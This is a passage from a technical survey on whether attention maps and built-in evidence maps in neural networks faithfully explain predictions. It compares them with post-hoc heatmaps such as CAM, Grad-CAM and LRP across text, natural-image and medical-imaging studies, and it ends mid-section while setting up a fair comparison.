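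They proposed stricter tests. First, they retrained the network with uniform weights, to see whether the task needed attention at all. On two news datasets the score hardly fell, and they dropped both, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Then they trained eight networks from different random seeds to learn how much the weights vary anyway. Finally, they trained an adversary, a complete network that had to match the original's outputs on every text while keeping its attention as different as possible. Its loss for each text was

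$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $\hat y$ is the output, $\alpha$ the attention weights, and $a$ and $b$ mark the adversary and the original. TVD and KL are measures of difference between distributions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary gains by moving its attention. The table gives F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, for their four remaining tasks.

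| Task | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights | F1, adversary | Divergence of adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

A single network can match the original's accuracy with clearly different attention. Making the attention weights diverge further lowered F1 substantially on the diabetes task, to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, but F1 hardly changed on IMDb, where it was still 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615.

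Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention is a test in which they gave fixed weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. The learned weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task, but this does not show that they are faithful. If a person underlined the telling words in each review, the underlining might also help the simpler network, but it would reveal nothing about how the original network works.

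The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, but Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that the weights are far from arbitrary.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, cites a warning that what holds for images may not hold for text, because people understand the two so differently. That difference affects how convincing an attention map looks, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same for both, so arguments that rest only on the arithmetic should apply to images too.

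The number of classes makes a larger difference. Attention pooling over a 7 by 7 grid has 49 weights. With two classes and a linear classifier, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so the weights can move in 47 independent directions without changing that difference or their sum. With 1,000 classes, keeping the probabilities exactly the same means preserving 999 differences, which is usually enough to determine all 49 weights. Other weights may still match the probabilities closely. A map from a network that only separates "lesion" from "no lesion" is therefore especially easy to replace. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly note that two-class tasks leave the weights a lot of freedom, and that the question-answering task with the most possible answers was hard to manipulate.

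In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) use "attention" to mean post-hoc heatmaps rather than built-in attention. They tested heatmaps from five methods, including CAM, Grad-CAM and LRP, on a VGG16 network that classifies birds. They divided 180 people into nine groups. One group saw only the network's predictions, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. People who saw heatmaps were not significantly better at judging when the network would be right or wrong than people who saw none. They also rated the heatmaps' usefulness at about 2 out of 9, against more than 7 for explanations based on named concepts or on changes that would alter the network's answer. These results are evidence about how much post-hoc heatmaps help people. Akula and Zhu assumed that the heatmaps were faithful to the network and did not test this.

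### Mosaics in which one segment decides the label

Photographs rarely come with a record of which part should decide their label. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) first used boxes that people had drawn around objects as a rough substitute. Whenever an image captioning network named an object, they compared its attention map, a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with the box around that object. The average cosine similarity was 0.54, against 0.24 for 20 random cells. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because even a uniform map has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a box that fills a quarter of the image. A fairer comparison uses only the map's 20 brightest cells, which scored 0.43.

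Pandey and colleagues then built a task in which they know which part of each image determines the label. Each input is a mosaic of $m$ segments, usually nine. One foreground segment determines the label, and the rest are background drawn without regard to it. The training data give the label but not the position of the foreground segment. The network uses attention pooling. A focus network $f$ scores each segment separately, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and a classifier receives the weighted sum of the segments. The classifier has no other input, and the network does not mix information between segments before pooling. They score the attention map by the share of mosaics in which $f$ ranks the foreground segment above all the background segments, and call this share FT, for "focus true".

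They used points in a plane as segments and found three ways for a network to be fully accurate with poor focus. In one case, with three classes, the focus network learns to score foreground segments of classes 1 and 3 above the background and those of class 2 below it. In an invented example, every background segment scores 0, a foreground segment of class 1 or 3 scores 5, and one of class 2 scores −5.

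| Class of mosaic | Weight of foreground segment | Weight of each background segment | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0.949 | 0.006 | Almost only the foreground |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.125 | Almost only the average background |

The classifier can learn to predict "class 2" whenever it receives plain background, and so classify every mosaic correctly. But the foreground segment has the highest weight only in classes 1 and 3, so if the classes are equally common, the focus is correct in two mosaics out of three. Pandey and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on 200 mosaics and got this result, with 100% accuracy and about 67% correct focus, even though a network with perfect accuracy and perfect focus existed.

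For class 2, the map points to background segments unrelated to the label, but no other segment would be a better choice. In the invented example, the network infers class 2 from the absence of classes 1 and 3, so replacing the class 2 segment with another piece of background would not change the answer. No single segment shows that absence, yet the softmax weights must still add up to one, so they fall on some segments anyway. FT measures whether the map finds the segment that determines the true label, so a low score can result from an odd strategy in the network as well as from a misleading map.

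The second case arises when the focus network is too simple. If no straight line separates foreground from background, a linear focus network cannot rank every foreground segment first. The classifier can compensate for the focus network's mistakes, and the trained pair again reached 100% accuracy with about 67% correct focus.

In the third case, the classifier is powerful enough that it does not need good focus. Before training, the focus network gives each of nine segments a weight of about 1/9, so the foreground segment contributes only about a ninth of the average. A flexible classifier can still tell the classes apart if their averages do not overlap. It learns to do so before the focus network learns anything useful, and its accurate predictions then leave little error for the focus network to learn from. Pandey and colleagues found 100% accuracy with about 70% correct focus.

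They also tested mosaics of nine small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The foreground was a car, a plane or a bird, and the background photographs came from the other seven classes. Both networks were convolutional. The weighted sum combined either the raw pixels or the features from the sixth layer of the focus network. They tried several ways of making the weights sparse, meaning concentrated on a few segments.

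| How scores become weights | Accuracy, pixels summed | Correct focus, pixels summed | Accuracy, features summed | Correct focus, features summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Softmax with a penalty on spread-out weights | 94.8% | 80.0% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax, which sets many weights to exactly 0 | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax, which uses squared scores | 95.2% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 91.3% |
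| Hard attention, which passes on one segment | 92.1% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 86.5% |

With an ordinary softmax on raw pixels, the network classified at least 15% of the test mosaics correctly while giving the most attention to a background photograph. Using sparsemax or spherical softmax on raw pixels instead raised correct focus by more than ten points with almost no change in accuracy, so the improvement could not be detected from accuracy alone.

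However, sparse attention does not always help. Sparsemax did not improve on softmax when the network summed features. On a synthetic dataset with summed inputs, correct focus was 77.8% for softmax, 77.1% for sparsemax and 71.8% for spherical softmax. For text, Bibal and colleagues report that Meister and others found that training attention to be sparse generally made it agree less with other explainers.

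### Attention heatmaps on pathology slides

The closest thing to a direct test of attention against post-hoc explanation on real images comes from pathology. A scanned tissue slide is too large for one pass through a network, so software cuts it into thousands of patches, encodes each one separately and pools the features by attention. Only the whole slide has a label. This set-up is called multiple instance learning, and its users commonly show the attention weights as a heatmap of the slide.

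Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, compared attention heatmaps with several post-hoc explainers on the same trained networks. Their own method adapts LRP to these networks by treating the attention weights as constants and dividing each pooled feature among the patches in proportion to their contributions. If a linear classifier follows the pooling, each patch's LRP score is $a_i(w_c\cdot\ell_i)$, whereas the attention map shows only $a_i$ and leaves out the factor $w_c\cdot\ell_i$.

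Their first test used "bags" of handwritten digits, where it is known which digits support or oppose each answer. In one task, the answer is yes if a bag contains more different digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9, so an 8 supports a yes and a 7 opposes it. The score is higher when an explainer ranks supporting digits highest and opposing digits lowest. Attention scored 0.45, hardly better than random values at 0.42, while LRP scored 0.91 and Integrated Gradients 0.93.

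That score penalises attention for lacking a sign. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate score for supporting evidence on another of the digit tasks. Ordinary attention scored 86.8 out of 100 at finding the supporting digits but 53.1 when the opposing digits counted equally, which implies only about 19 for the opposing digits alone. On this task, then, the ordinary map was a fair guide to supporting evidence but almost useless for opposing evidence. The paper's remedy is to train a second set of attention weights that must stay close to the first but lead to a different answer. Using the second map for the opposing evidence raised the combined score to 89.7, while the score for supporting digits stayed at 86.8.

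On real slides nobody knows the true evidence, so Hense and colleagues removed patches in order of their rank and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. A lower value means that the explainer put patches the network depended on first. These are the results for the networks with simple attention pooling:

| Task | Random order | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Each patch classified alone | LRP |
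|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in lymph nodes | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Papillomavirus in head and neck cancer | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Attention was better than a random order on three tasks, but for papillomavirus the difference was not significant. LRP was best on all four tasks. The encoder processes each patch separately, so mixing between patches before the pooling can't explain attention's poor results.

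Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, did worse than attention on classifying the type of lung cancer. In a second network, a transformer that lets patches exchange information, it did worse than attention on all four tasks, with values between 0.88 and 1.00. These results don't show that post-hoc heatmaps are generally better. The choice of post-hoc method mattered at least as much as whether the explanation was post-hoc or built in.

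Attention heatmaps can also mislead on slides without a tumour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) compares them with a class probability derived for each patch, using one network and parts of five slides. On the tumour-free slides, the attention heatmaps always showed strong false positives, most of which the patch probabilities avoided. Stretching the colours to each slide's own range adds to the problem, because at least one patch on every slide then gets the full "tumour" colour.

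Li and Su (2026) report two more failures in *GCE-MIL*. Keeping only the patches that attention selects lowered F1 by 0.078, so those patches were not enough for the prediction. Removing them barely changed the prediction, so they were not necessary either. They may still have been relevant, because a large tumour covers many patches, and when some are removed the rest can supply the same evidence.

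In March 2026, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues wrote in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that researchers had still barely investigated the validity of slide heatmaps, although people widely use them to check models and look for new signs of disease.

### Replacing the weights in a trained network

Anyone with access to a network's code can test whether its predictions depend on its attention map. The method is to let the network compute its features as usual, replace the weights just before the multiplication, and let the remaining layers run. The size of the change is the total variation distance between the old class probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

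$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_c |p_c - q_c|.$$

The class scores are worth recording too, because the softmax hides changes in confident predictions. With two classes, a drop in the score difference from 10 to 7 lowers the predicted class's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9991.

The **uniform-weights test** replaces each weight with $1/n$ in attention pooling over $n$ places. For a sigmoid map such as CBAM's, the natural replacement is the map's average, which removes the pattern but keeps the overall strength of the features. A network with several attention modules needs the test for each module separately and for all of them together. Wiegreffe and Pinter's version trains the network with uniform weights from the start. This tests whether the task needs attention, but a trained network may depend heavily on its map even if it could have learned the task without one.

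Jain and Wallace's test, which randomly permutes the attention weights 100 times and takes the median change in the output, also works for image grids. Shuffling a nearly flat map changes the output very little, however the network uses the map, so the result needs to be read alongside the spread of the weights. The same applies to modules that multiply by $1+M$, because their factors can differ by at most a factor of two.

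One test replaces a network's attention map with the map that a second network, trained in the same way from a different random seed, computes for the same image. If the two maps differ clearly and the first network's output stays the same, neither map can be singled out as the explanation for the prediction. If the maps are nearly identical, the swap changes too little to test whether the prediction depends on the map.

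An output that hardly moves under any of these replacements is strong evidence against using the map to explain that prediction. An output that does move shows only that the weights matter. The earlier example had attention of 0.9 and 0.1 on places that would add 0.1 and 5 at full weight:

| Weights | First place | Second place | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.55 |
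| Swapped | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.51 |

This map passes both tests because the score changes a great deal. But the map is brightest at the place that supplies only 15% of the score, and both replacements raise the score by moving attention away from that place. Finding out which places support the prediction requires computing each contribution $a_i(w_c\cdot\ell_i)$ or removing the places one at a time.

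## Networks whose own map produces the class score

With attention pooling, each location contributes its weight times the evidence in its features, but the attention map shows only the weight. Some stricter designs compute an evidence map for each class and use its sum or average as the class score, so the map shows each location's full contribution. Others multiply the features by a mask of zeros and ones, so the classifier receives nothing from locations outside the mask.

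### Evidence maps that add up to the score

Brendel and Bethge created BagNet in 2019 by replacing most of the 3 by 3 kernels in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 kernels. A 1 by 1 kernel does not widen the receptive field, so each cell of the final grid depends on only a small patch of the image, 33 by 33 pixels in the largest version. A linear layer scores each patch for every class, and the network averages each class's scores across patches.

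Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *SoftCAM*, the conference version of the work on Soft-CAM, carry the idea over to ordinary networks. They keep the convolutional layers and change only the end: a 1 by 1 convolution scores every cell for every class, and the average of each class's map goes into the softmax. Because the map $E_c$ exists during training, they can also penalise its values:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda_1\sum_{i,c}|E_c(i)| + \lambda_2\sum_{i,c}E_c(i)^2 .$$

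The first penalty, the lasso, pushes weak values to zero and leaves a sparse map. The second, the ridge, mainly shrinks large values and leaves a dense map. (The paper prints the ridge term without the square, which for a single number would make it the same as the lasso.)

SCOUTER, which Li, Wang and colleagues published in 2021, computes class scores from attention. Each class has its own attention map $a^c$ over the final feature grid, whereas CBAM's map is not class-specific. The network sums the weighted features to get the class score $\sum_i a_i^c v_i$, with no classifier afterwards. Here $v_i$ is the sum of the features at place $i$ and is the same for all classes. Because each place contributes $a_i^c v_i$ to the score, the attention map alone can rank the places wrongly if $v_i$ varies much across the image.

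### The same map from an ordinary ResNet

Soft-CAM swaps the last two steps of an ordinary ResNet, the averaging and the linear layer. CAM already relies on the fact that their order does not affect the class score. With the same weights, Soft-CAM's evidence map $E_c$ is therefore CAM's map $M_c$ plus the classifier's bias $b_c$ in every cell, and Grad-CAM's map $L_c$ at the same layer is the positive part of CAM's map divided by the number of cells $Z$:

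$$E_c(i) = M_c(i) + b_c, \qquad L_c(i) = \frac1Z\max\big(0,\,M_c(i)\big).$$

A grid of four cells with a bias of 2 shows how far the pictures can differ all the same:

| Cell | CAM | Soft-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The class score is 2 in every case. Soft-CAM shows evidence for the class in every cell, and Grad-CAM shows it in one. The maps differ only because of the ReLU and the bias, which Soft-CAM spreads evenly over the grid.

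The sign of a cell in an evidence map means little. Adding the same map to the evidence maps of all classes raises all the scores equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image and still show different evidence maps for "disease". With two classes, only the difference between the two maps affects the prediction, so that difference is safer to plot. This also weakens one of the measures in the Soft-CAM study, the share of positive cells in images with disease. On retinal photographs, the lasso raised this share from 0.28 to 0.55 with ResNet-50, but adding the same map to both evidence maps could do the same without changing any prediction.

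Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, prove the same identity and conclude from it that a convolutional network with average pooling and a linear classifier is already a self-explainable model, whose prototypes, or typical examples, are the weight vectors of its classes. They also show that these prototypes are poor because the weights reflect what separates a class from the others, not what the class looks like. On three datasets, the cosine similarity between a class's weight vector and the pooled features of its images averaged only about 0.5.

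Djoumessi and Berens call CAM a post-hoc heuristic and contrast it with their own map, which their network uses to predict. The order of the steps does differ, but a ResNet that averages its features first computes the same score from the same weights, so the outputs can't reveal which order it used. Their follow-up, *TTE-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026), illustrates this equivalence by converting a trained network, replacing its classifier with a convolution that starts from the original weights. It reports that the network keeps its accuracy and that the maps are competitive with post-hoc methods. For a ResNet whose weights stay unchanged, competitive maps are almost inevitable, because they are CAM plus a constant.

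The identity fails for VGG-16 because it has several fully connected layers with a ReLU between them. Suppose two cells have the values 4 and 0, and a hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. Averaging first gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$, while applying the unit in each cell and then averaging gives $(3+0)/2 = 1.5$. Soft-CAM therefore turns VGG-16 into a different function, so Grad-CAM on the original network need not match Soft-CAM's map.

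For ResNet-50, then, any advantage of Soft-CAM over CAM or Grad-CAM must come from retraining the network or from the penalty on the map, not from the map being built in.

An experiment by Draelos and Carin suggests how much a training penalty can improve a heatmap. Their chest CT network ends in a single linear layer, so HiResCAM divides its score exactly and is fast enough to compute at every training step. They trained the network once with the classification loss alone and once with an added penalty on any evidence outside the organ where the abnormality can occur. Then they measured how much of the heatmap fell within the permitted organs, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the penalty, Grad-CAM scored 20.1 and HiResCAM 20.7. With it, they scored 21.4 and 27.6. Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM on the original network gained only 0.6 points, while adding the penalty raised HiResCAM's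 score by 6.9. The size of that gain is unsurprising, because the penalty used organ outlines and trained the network on nearly the same thing that the score measures. HiResCAM is usually considered a post-hoc method, but here it was part of the training loss.

### What the Soft-CAM study found

Djoumessi and Berens trained ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on three kinds of medical image: retinal photographs with or without diabetic retinopathy, OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) with or without the deposits called drusen, and chest X-rays with or without pneumonia. For each task, they trained three versions of each network: the original, plain Soft-CAM, and Soft-CAM with the lasso.

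| Network | Retinal photographs | OCT scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, original | 90.7% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16, Soft-CAM | 91.5% | 99.4% | 95.7% |
| VGG-16, Soft-CAM with lasso | 91.1% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50, original | 89.9% | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50, Soft-CAM | 89.9% | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-50, Soft-CAM with lasso | 89.5% | 99.6% | 94.1% |

The new ending reduces accuracy slightly or not at all. The largest loss is 1.2 points, on chest X-rays with ResNet-50. The OCT test set has only 250 images per class, so the differences in that column amount to one to four images. The study does not report how accuracy or the main explanation scores vary across random seeds, so it is impossible to tell small differences from random variation between training runs.

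The Soft-CAM paper compared its maps with five post-hoc methods: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LayerCAM, ScoreCAM and Guided Backpropagation. LayerCAM multiplies each feature by its own positive gradient, and ScoreCAM weights each feature map by its effect on the class score when used as a mask. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient back to the pixels but lets only positive values through. All five ran on the original networks, while the Soft-CAM maps came from the retrained ones, so every comparison changes both the network and the explanation method.

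The faithfulness test divided each image into about 225 patches of 33 by 33 pixels, covered the highest-ranked patches in turn and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. The scores below are areas under the confidence curve for the first 15 patches, and lower is better.

| Network and images | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | Soft-CAM | Soft-CAM with lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retinal photographs | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
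| ResNet-50, OCT scans | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| VGG-16, retinal photographs | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, OCT scans | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| VGG-16, chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Guided Backpropagation came first on retinal photographs with both networks and on OCT scans with VGG-16. On retinal photographs with ResNet-50, the two Soft-CAM maps were the worst of the seven, although the paper describes them as performing "slightly below" the best post-hoc methods. Without the penalty, Soft-CAM beat Guided Backpropagation only on chest X-rays with ResNet-50. When the curve ran to 30 patches, it also did so on OCT scans with that network (0.61 against 0.68). Guided Backpropagation's fine resolution is a likely reason for its success, because the lesions in a retinal photograph can be much smaller than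 a cell of Soft-CAM's 16 by 16 grid. There is still reason to doubt the method, because Draelos and Carin cite earlier work in which it kept producing convincing heatmaps after the network's weights had been randomised.

The only large gain is the lasso's 0.57 on OCT scans with ResNet-50. By the identity above, Grad-CAM on the penalised network would return the positive part of the same map, shifted by the bias, and should score about as well, so the 0.57 is evidence for the penalty rather than for the built-in map. The score may also partly reflect that the penalised network depends on fewer patches and so loses confidence sooner when they are removed.

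Results with more than two classes were also mixed. The lasso version had the best score in three of the four combinations of network and dataset. The exception was retinal photographs with VGG-16, where LayerCAM scored 0.869 and the lasso version scored 0.882. The plain version scored worse than Guided Backpropagation on OCT scans with both networks.

The chest X-ray evaluation also included "precision", the share of the map's positive evidence that fell inside the box marking the pneumonia, and "sensitivity", the map's average brightness within that box. The table leaves out Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, which scored lower than Soft-CAM on both measures.

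| Map | Precision, ResNet-50 | Precision, VGG-16 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.373 | 0.252 | 0.260 |
| LayerCAM | 0.456 | 0.401 | 0.300 | 0.120 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.470 | 0.403 | 0.318 | 0.303 |
| Soft-CAM | 0.526 | 0.461 | 0.251 | 0.355 |
| Soft-CAM with lasso | 0.654 | 0.519 | 0.182 | 0.320 |
| Soft-CAM with ridge | 0.440 | 0.412 | 0.316 | 0.396 |

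Grad-CAM and plain Soft-CAM are mathematically the same map on ResNet-50, where they agree to within 0.001, but not on VGG-16, where they differ clearly. The lasso penalty gives a small, well-placed spot that misses much of the box, while the ridge penalty covers more of the box but also more of the area outside it.

The results on OCT scans appear to contradict this agreement. The score here is the share of the 15 brightest patches that overlapped a lesion marked by clinicians. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.15, plain Soft-CAM 0.46 and the lasso version 0.86. Retraining could in principle explain the gap between the first two. But on these scans, all five post-hoc methods have the same printed scores for ResNet-50 as for VGG-16, to two decimals (0.12, 0.11, 0.15, 0.36 and 0.30). Two different networks are very unlikely to produce five matching pairs, so at least one column was probably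 miscopied. Until someone corrects it, the OCT localisation results are weak evidence for a gain over post-hoc maps.

### Masks that remove features before classification

Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2022), in *Bounded logit attention*, replace average pooling with an average over a chosen subset of cells. A single linear filter $u$ gives each cell a value $g_i = u\cdot f_i$. The module cuts off everything above zero and applies a softmax with a scaling factor $\theta$:

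$$\ell_i = \min(g_i,\,0), \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\theta\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta\ell_j}} .$$

During training, the $q_i$ serve as attention weights. Afterwards, the module keeps only the cells with $\ell_i = 0$ and weights them equally. The cut-off makes this switch less abrupt, because the cells that the module keeps already have equal weights. For example, if four cells have $g$ of 3, 0.5, −2 and −40, and $\theta$ is 0.1 as in the paper, the training weights are 0.35, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.01, and the final weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The switch can still change a weight considerably, as it does for the third cell, which goes from 0.29 to 0.

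With hard selection, cells that are dark in the mask are excluded from the class score. Changing a dark cell's features can affect the prediction only if the change brings the cell into the selection. But the mask is not specific to a class, and a selected cell can count against the predicted class. If the classifier is linear, CAM computed on the selected cells shows how much each cell counts for or against a class, since the class score is the average of the CAM values over those cells plus the bias.

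Baumhauer and colleagues trained 20 networks for each setting on a frozen EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network. With a version that also ignores low-weight cells during training, mean accuracy stayed at 99.1% for cats and dogs, fell from 83.6% to 82.7% for 120 dog breeds, and rose from 67.9% to 68.0% for 200 bird species. The classification loss rose much more, from 1.30 to 2.15 for birds, so the probabilities got worse while the top answer mostly stayed the same.

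They also froze the classifier and trained only the selection module. Average accuracy did not change significantly, but it varied more between runs. They point out that one can then keep predicting with the original network and show the mask only as a post-hoc explanation. The same trained module is therefore built-in or post-hoc depending on which output is used for the prediction.

To see whether that would be reasonable, they compared the learned weights with the original network's response to occlusion. They used a method called LIME, covering random sets of image patches 1,000 times and fitting a linear model to the results. The figures are average rank correlations with LIME's ranking of the patches.

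| Images | CAM | Bounded logit attention |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Dog breeds | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Bird species | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The learned mask did better than CAM on two of three datasets, although the mask came from a modified network and CAM divides the original network's score exactly. In a survey, 62 volunteers preferred the masks in 71% of cases and CAM in 14%, but they were judging how reasonable the maps looked.

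*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) uses masks at several depths of the network. Each of the last two or three stages feeds a small sub-network that decides, cell by cell, whether to keep the features or set them to zero. The network enlarges the masked grids to a common size, adds them up and classifies the result. Alshami and colleagues describe the outcome as "what you see causes what you get". An extra loss pushes the share of kept cells in each mask towards a target such as 25%.

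This holds only for the masks taken together, because the network adds the masked grids and information from a place reaches the classifier if any one mask keeps it. Three masks that each keep 25% of the image can therefore let through up to 75% of it. The sub-networks that choose the cells also use an average over the whole image, so a place outside every mask can still affect the answer by changing what the masks let through elsewhere.

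The main tests use birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In Waterbirds, all or 95% of the training images, depending on the version, show water birds on water and land birds on land. In the test images, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The usual measure is accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classifies least accurately. In TravelingBirds, each of 200 species has its own kind of background in training and a random one in the test. The network is ConvNeXt-tiny, a modern convolutional design. "On bird" is the percentage of the heatmap's total that falls on the bird.

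| Network | Waterbirds 100%: worst group | On bird | Waterbirds 95%: worst group | On bird | TravelingBirds: accuracy | On bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.6 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 74.4 |
| Three masks, 25% | 73.6 | 60.1 | 91.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Three masks, 35% | 77.1 | 57.2 | 90.7 | 63.0 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| Two masks, 25% | 74.0 | 58.0 | 92.7 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 85.0 |
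| Two masks, 35% | 78.1 | 68.5 | 92.3 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 77.7 |

The gains in accuracy are large, far exceeding the standard deviations of up to about five points, but they depend on the network. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy went from 41.3% to 52.2% or 40.1% with ResNet-50, depending on the number of masks, and from 36.5% to about 38% with ResNet-101. Localisation improved less evenly. The gain on the 100% version is about 30% according to the text, but the best figure in the table is 11.3 points above the original. Three of the four settings are within three points of the original, which has a standard deviation of 6.

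All the "on bird" figures come from running Grad-CAM on the original and modified networks. Alshami and colleagues never score the masks, so their study cannot show whether a built-in mask is a better explanation than a post-hoc heatmap. Their survey has the same limitation because it compared only Grad-CAM heatmaps from the two networks. Its 107 participants preferred the modified network's heatmap in 70.7% of comparisons.

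The share of cells the masks keep affects the localisation score much more than accuracy. On the 95% version of Waterbirds with three masks, raising the target share from 10% to 40% cut the share of the heatmap on the bird from 84% to 42%, while worst-group accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 90.7%. The original network placed 64% of its heatmap on the bird in that experiment. With no target, the masks kept about 71% of the cells, and worst-group accuracy was still 89.5%, compared with 81.6% for the original network. Much of the improvement in accuracy therefore probably comes from the added layers and losses rather than from hiding the background.

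*AIM* also describes a failed version, which shows that a network with built-in masks may not mask anything out. Each mask acted directly on the features going into the next stage, but all the masks stayed fully open despite the penalty, and accuracy on 200 bird species dropped to 72.8%, from 86.8% without masks.

### Exact at the grid cell, but not at the pixel

An evidence map divides the class score exactly among the cells of the final grid, but not among the pixels of the image. In the Soft-CAM study, each cell of the ResNet-50 grid sits over a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but its receptive field is 427 pixels wide in an image 512 pixels wide. (This version of ResNet-50 shrinks the grid slightly later within its blocks than the original design, whose field is 483 pixels wide.) Pixels near the centre of the field usually affect the cell most, which is why the maps look sensible, but this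 is a tendency of trained networks that the exact division of the score doesn't guarantee.

Average pooling even lets the network move its evidence around. A 3 by 3 kernel with a 1 at its left edge and zeros elsewhere copies every feature one cell to the right. Apart from what falls off the edge of the grid, the average stays the same, and so do the class score and the training loss. Checking that the evidence map adds up to the class score therefore can't detect the shift, even though every bright spot is now 32 pixels away from what caused it.

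Bird species classification may be a practical example. CAM's map was exact at the level of cells, but its rank correlation with occlusion was 0.08, so it gave almost no indication of which patches would affect the class score if covered. Part of the disagreement may come from LIME, because covering patches produces images unlike any the network was trained on.

BagNet closes most of the gap by limiting each cell's view to 33 × 33 pixels, but this lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, its top five guesses included the right class for 87.6% of images, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A finer grid also lowered accuracy in a classifier by Boubekki and Clemmensen, which assigns each cell to its nearest prototype and combines the cells' votes. With features from the last block of a ResNet-34, it reached 75.2% on 200 bird species, compared with 79.1% for the original network. Adding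 features from two earlier blocks to make the map more detailed reduced accuracy to 52.8%. B-cos networks instead divide the score among the pixels themselves.

Anyone with access to the network can measure how much a bright cell depends on the rest of the image by blanking out everything except the square beneath the cell and recomputing the cell's evidence. In a BagNet, the value can't change as long as the 33-pixel patch stays visible. In a ResNet, a large change means that the cell was using other parts of the image or that the blank surroundings themselves disturbed it. Filling the surroundings with blurred pixels instead of black ones helps to tell which.

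## Setting up a fair comparison

Most comparisons of built-in and post-hoc maps, even careful ones, change both the network and the explainer, as the Soft-CAM study did. For *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) trained five networks based on ResNet-50 to recognise 16 stages of embryo development. Four had some form of attention and produced their own maps. The fifth was a plain network, which the researchers explained with five post-hoc methods.

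Because the five networks had nearly equal accuracy, between 70.2% and 71.3%, Gomez and colleagues inferred that any difference in faithfulness must come from the metric or from the choice between attention and post-hoc explanation. But each attention map also came from its own network, and the results suggest that this mattered. On metrics that hide the important areas, two attention networks ranked first and second. On metrics that reveal or keep those areas, all five post-hoc maps ranked above all four attention maps. Even a plain average of the last layer's feature maps, which ignores the class, beat every attention map. Since five such different explanations of one network all beat the maps of four other networks, the scores may depend more on the network than on the map.

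### Three model-explainer pairs

Separating the two effects takes one more measurement, a post-hoc map of the attention network:

| Cell | Network | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plain network | Grad-CAM |
| B | Network with the attention module | Grad-CAM |
| C | The same trained network as in B | Its own attention map |

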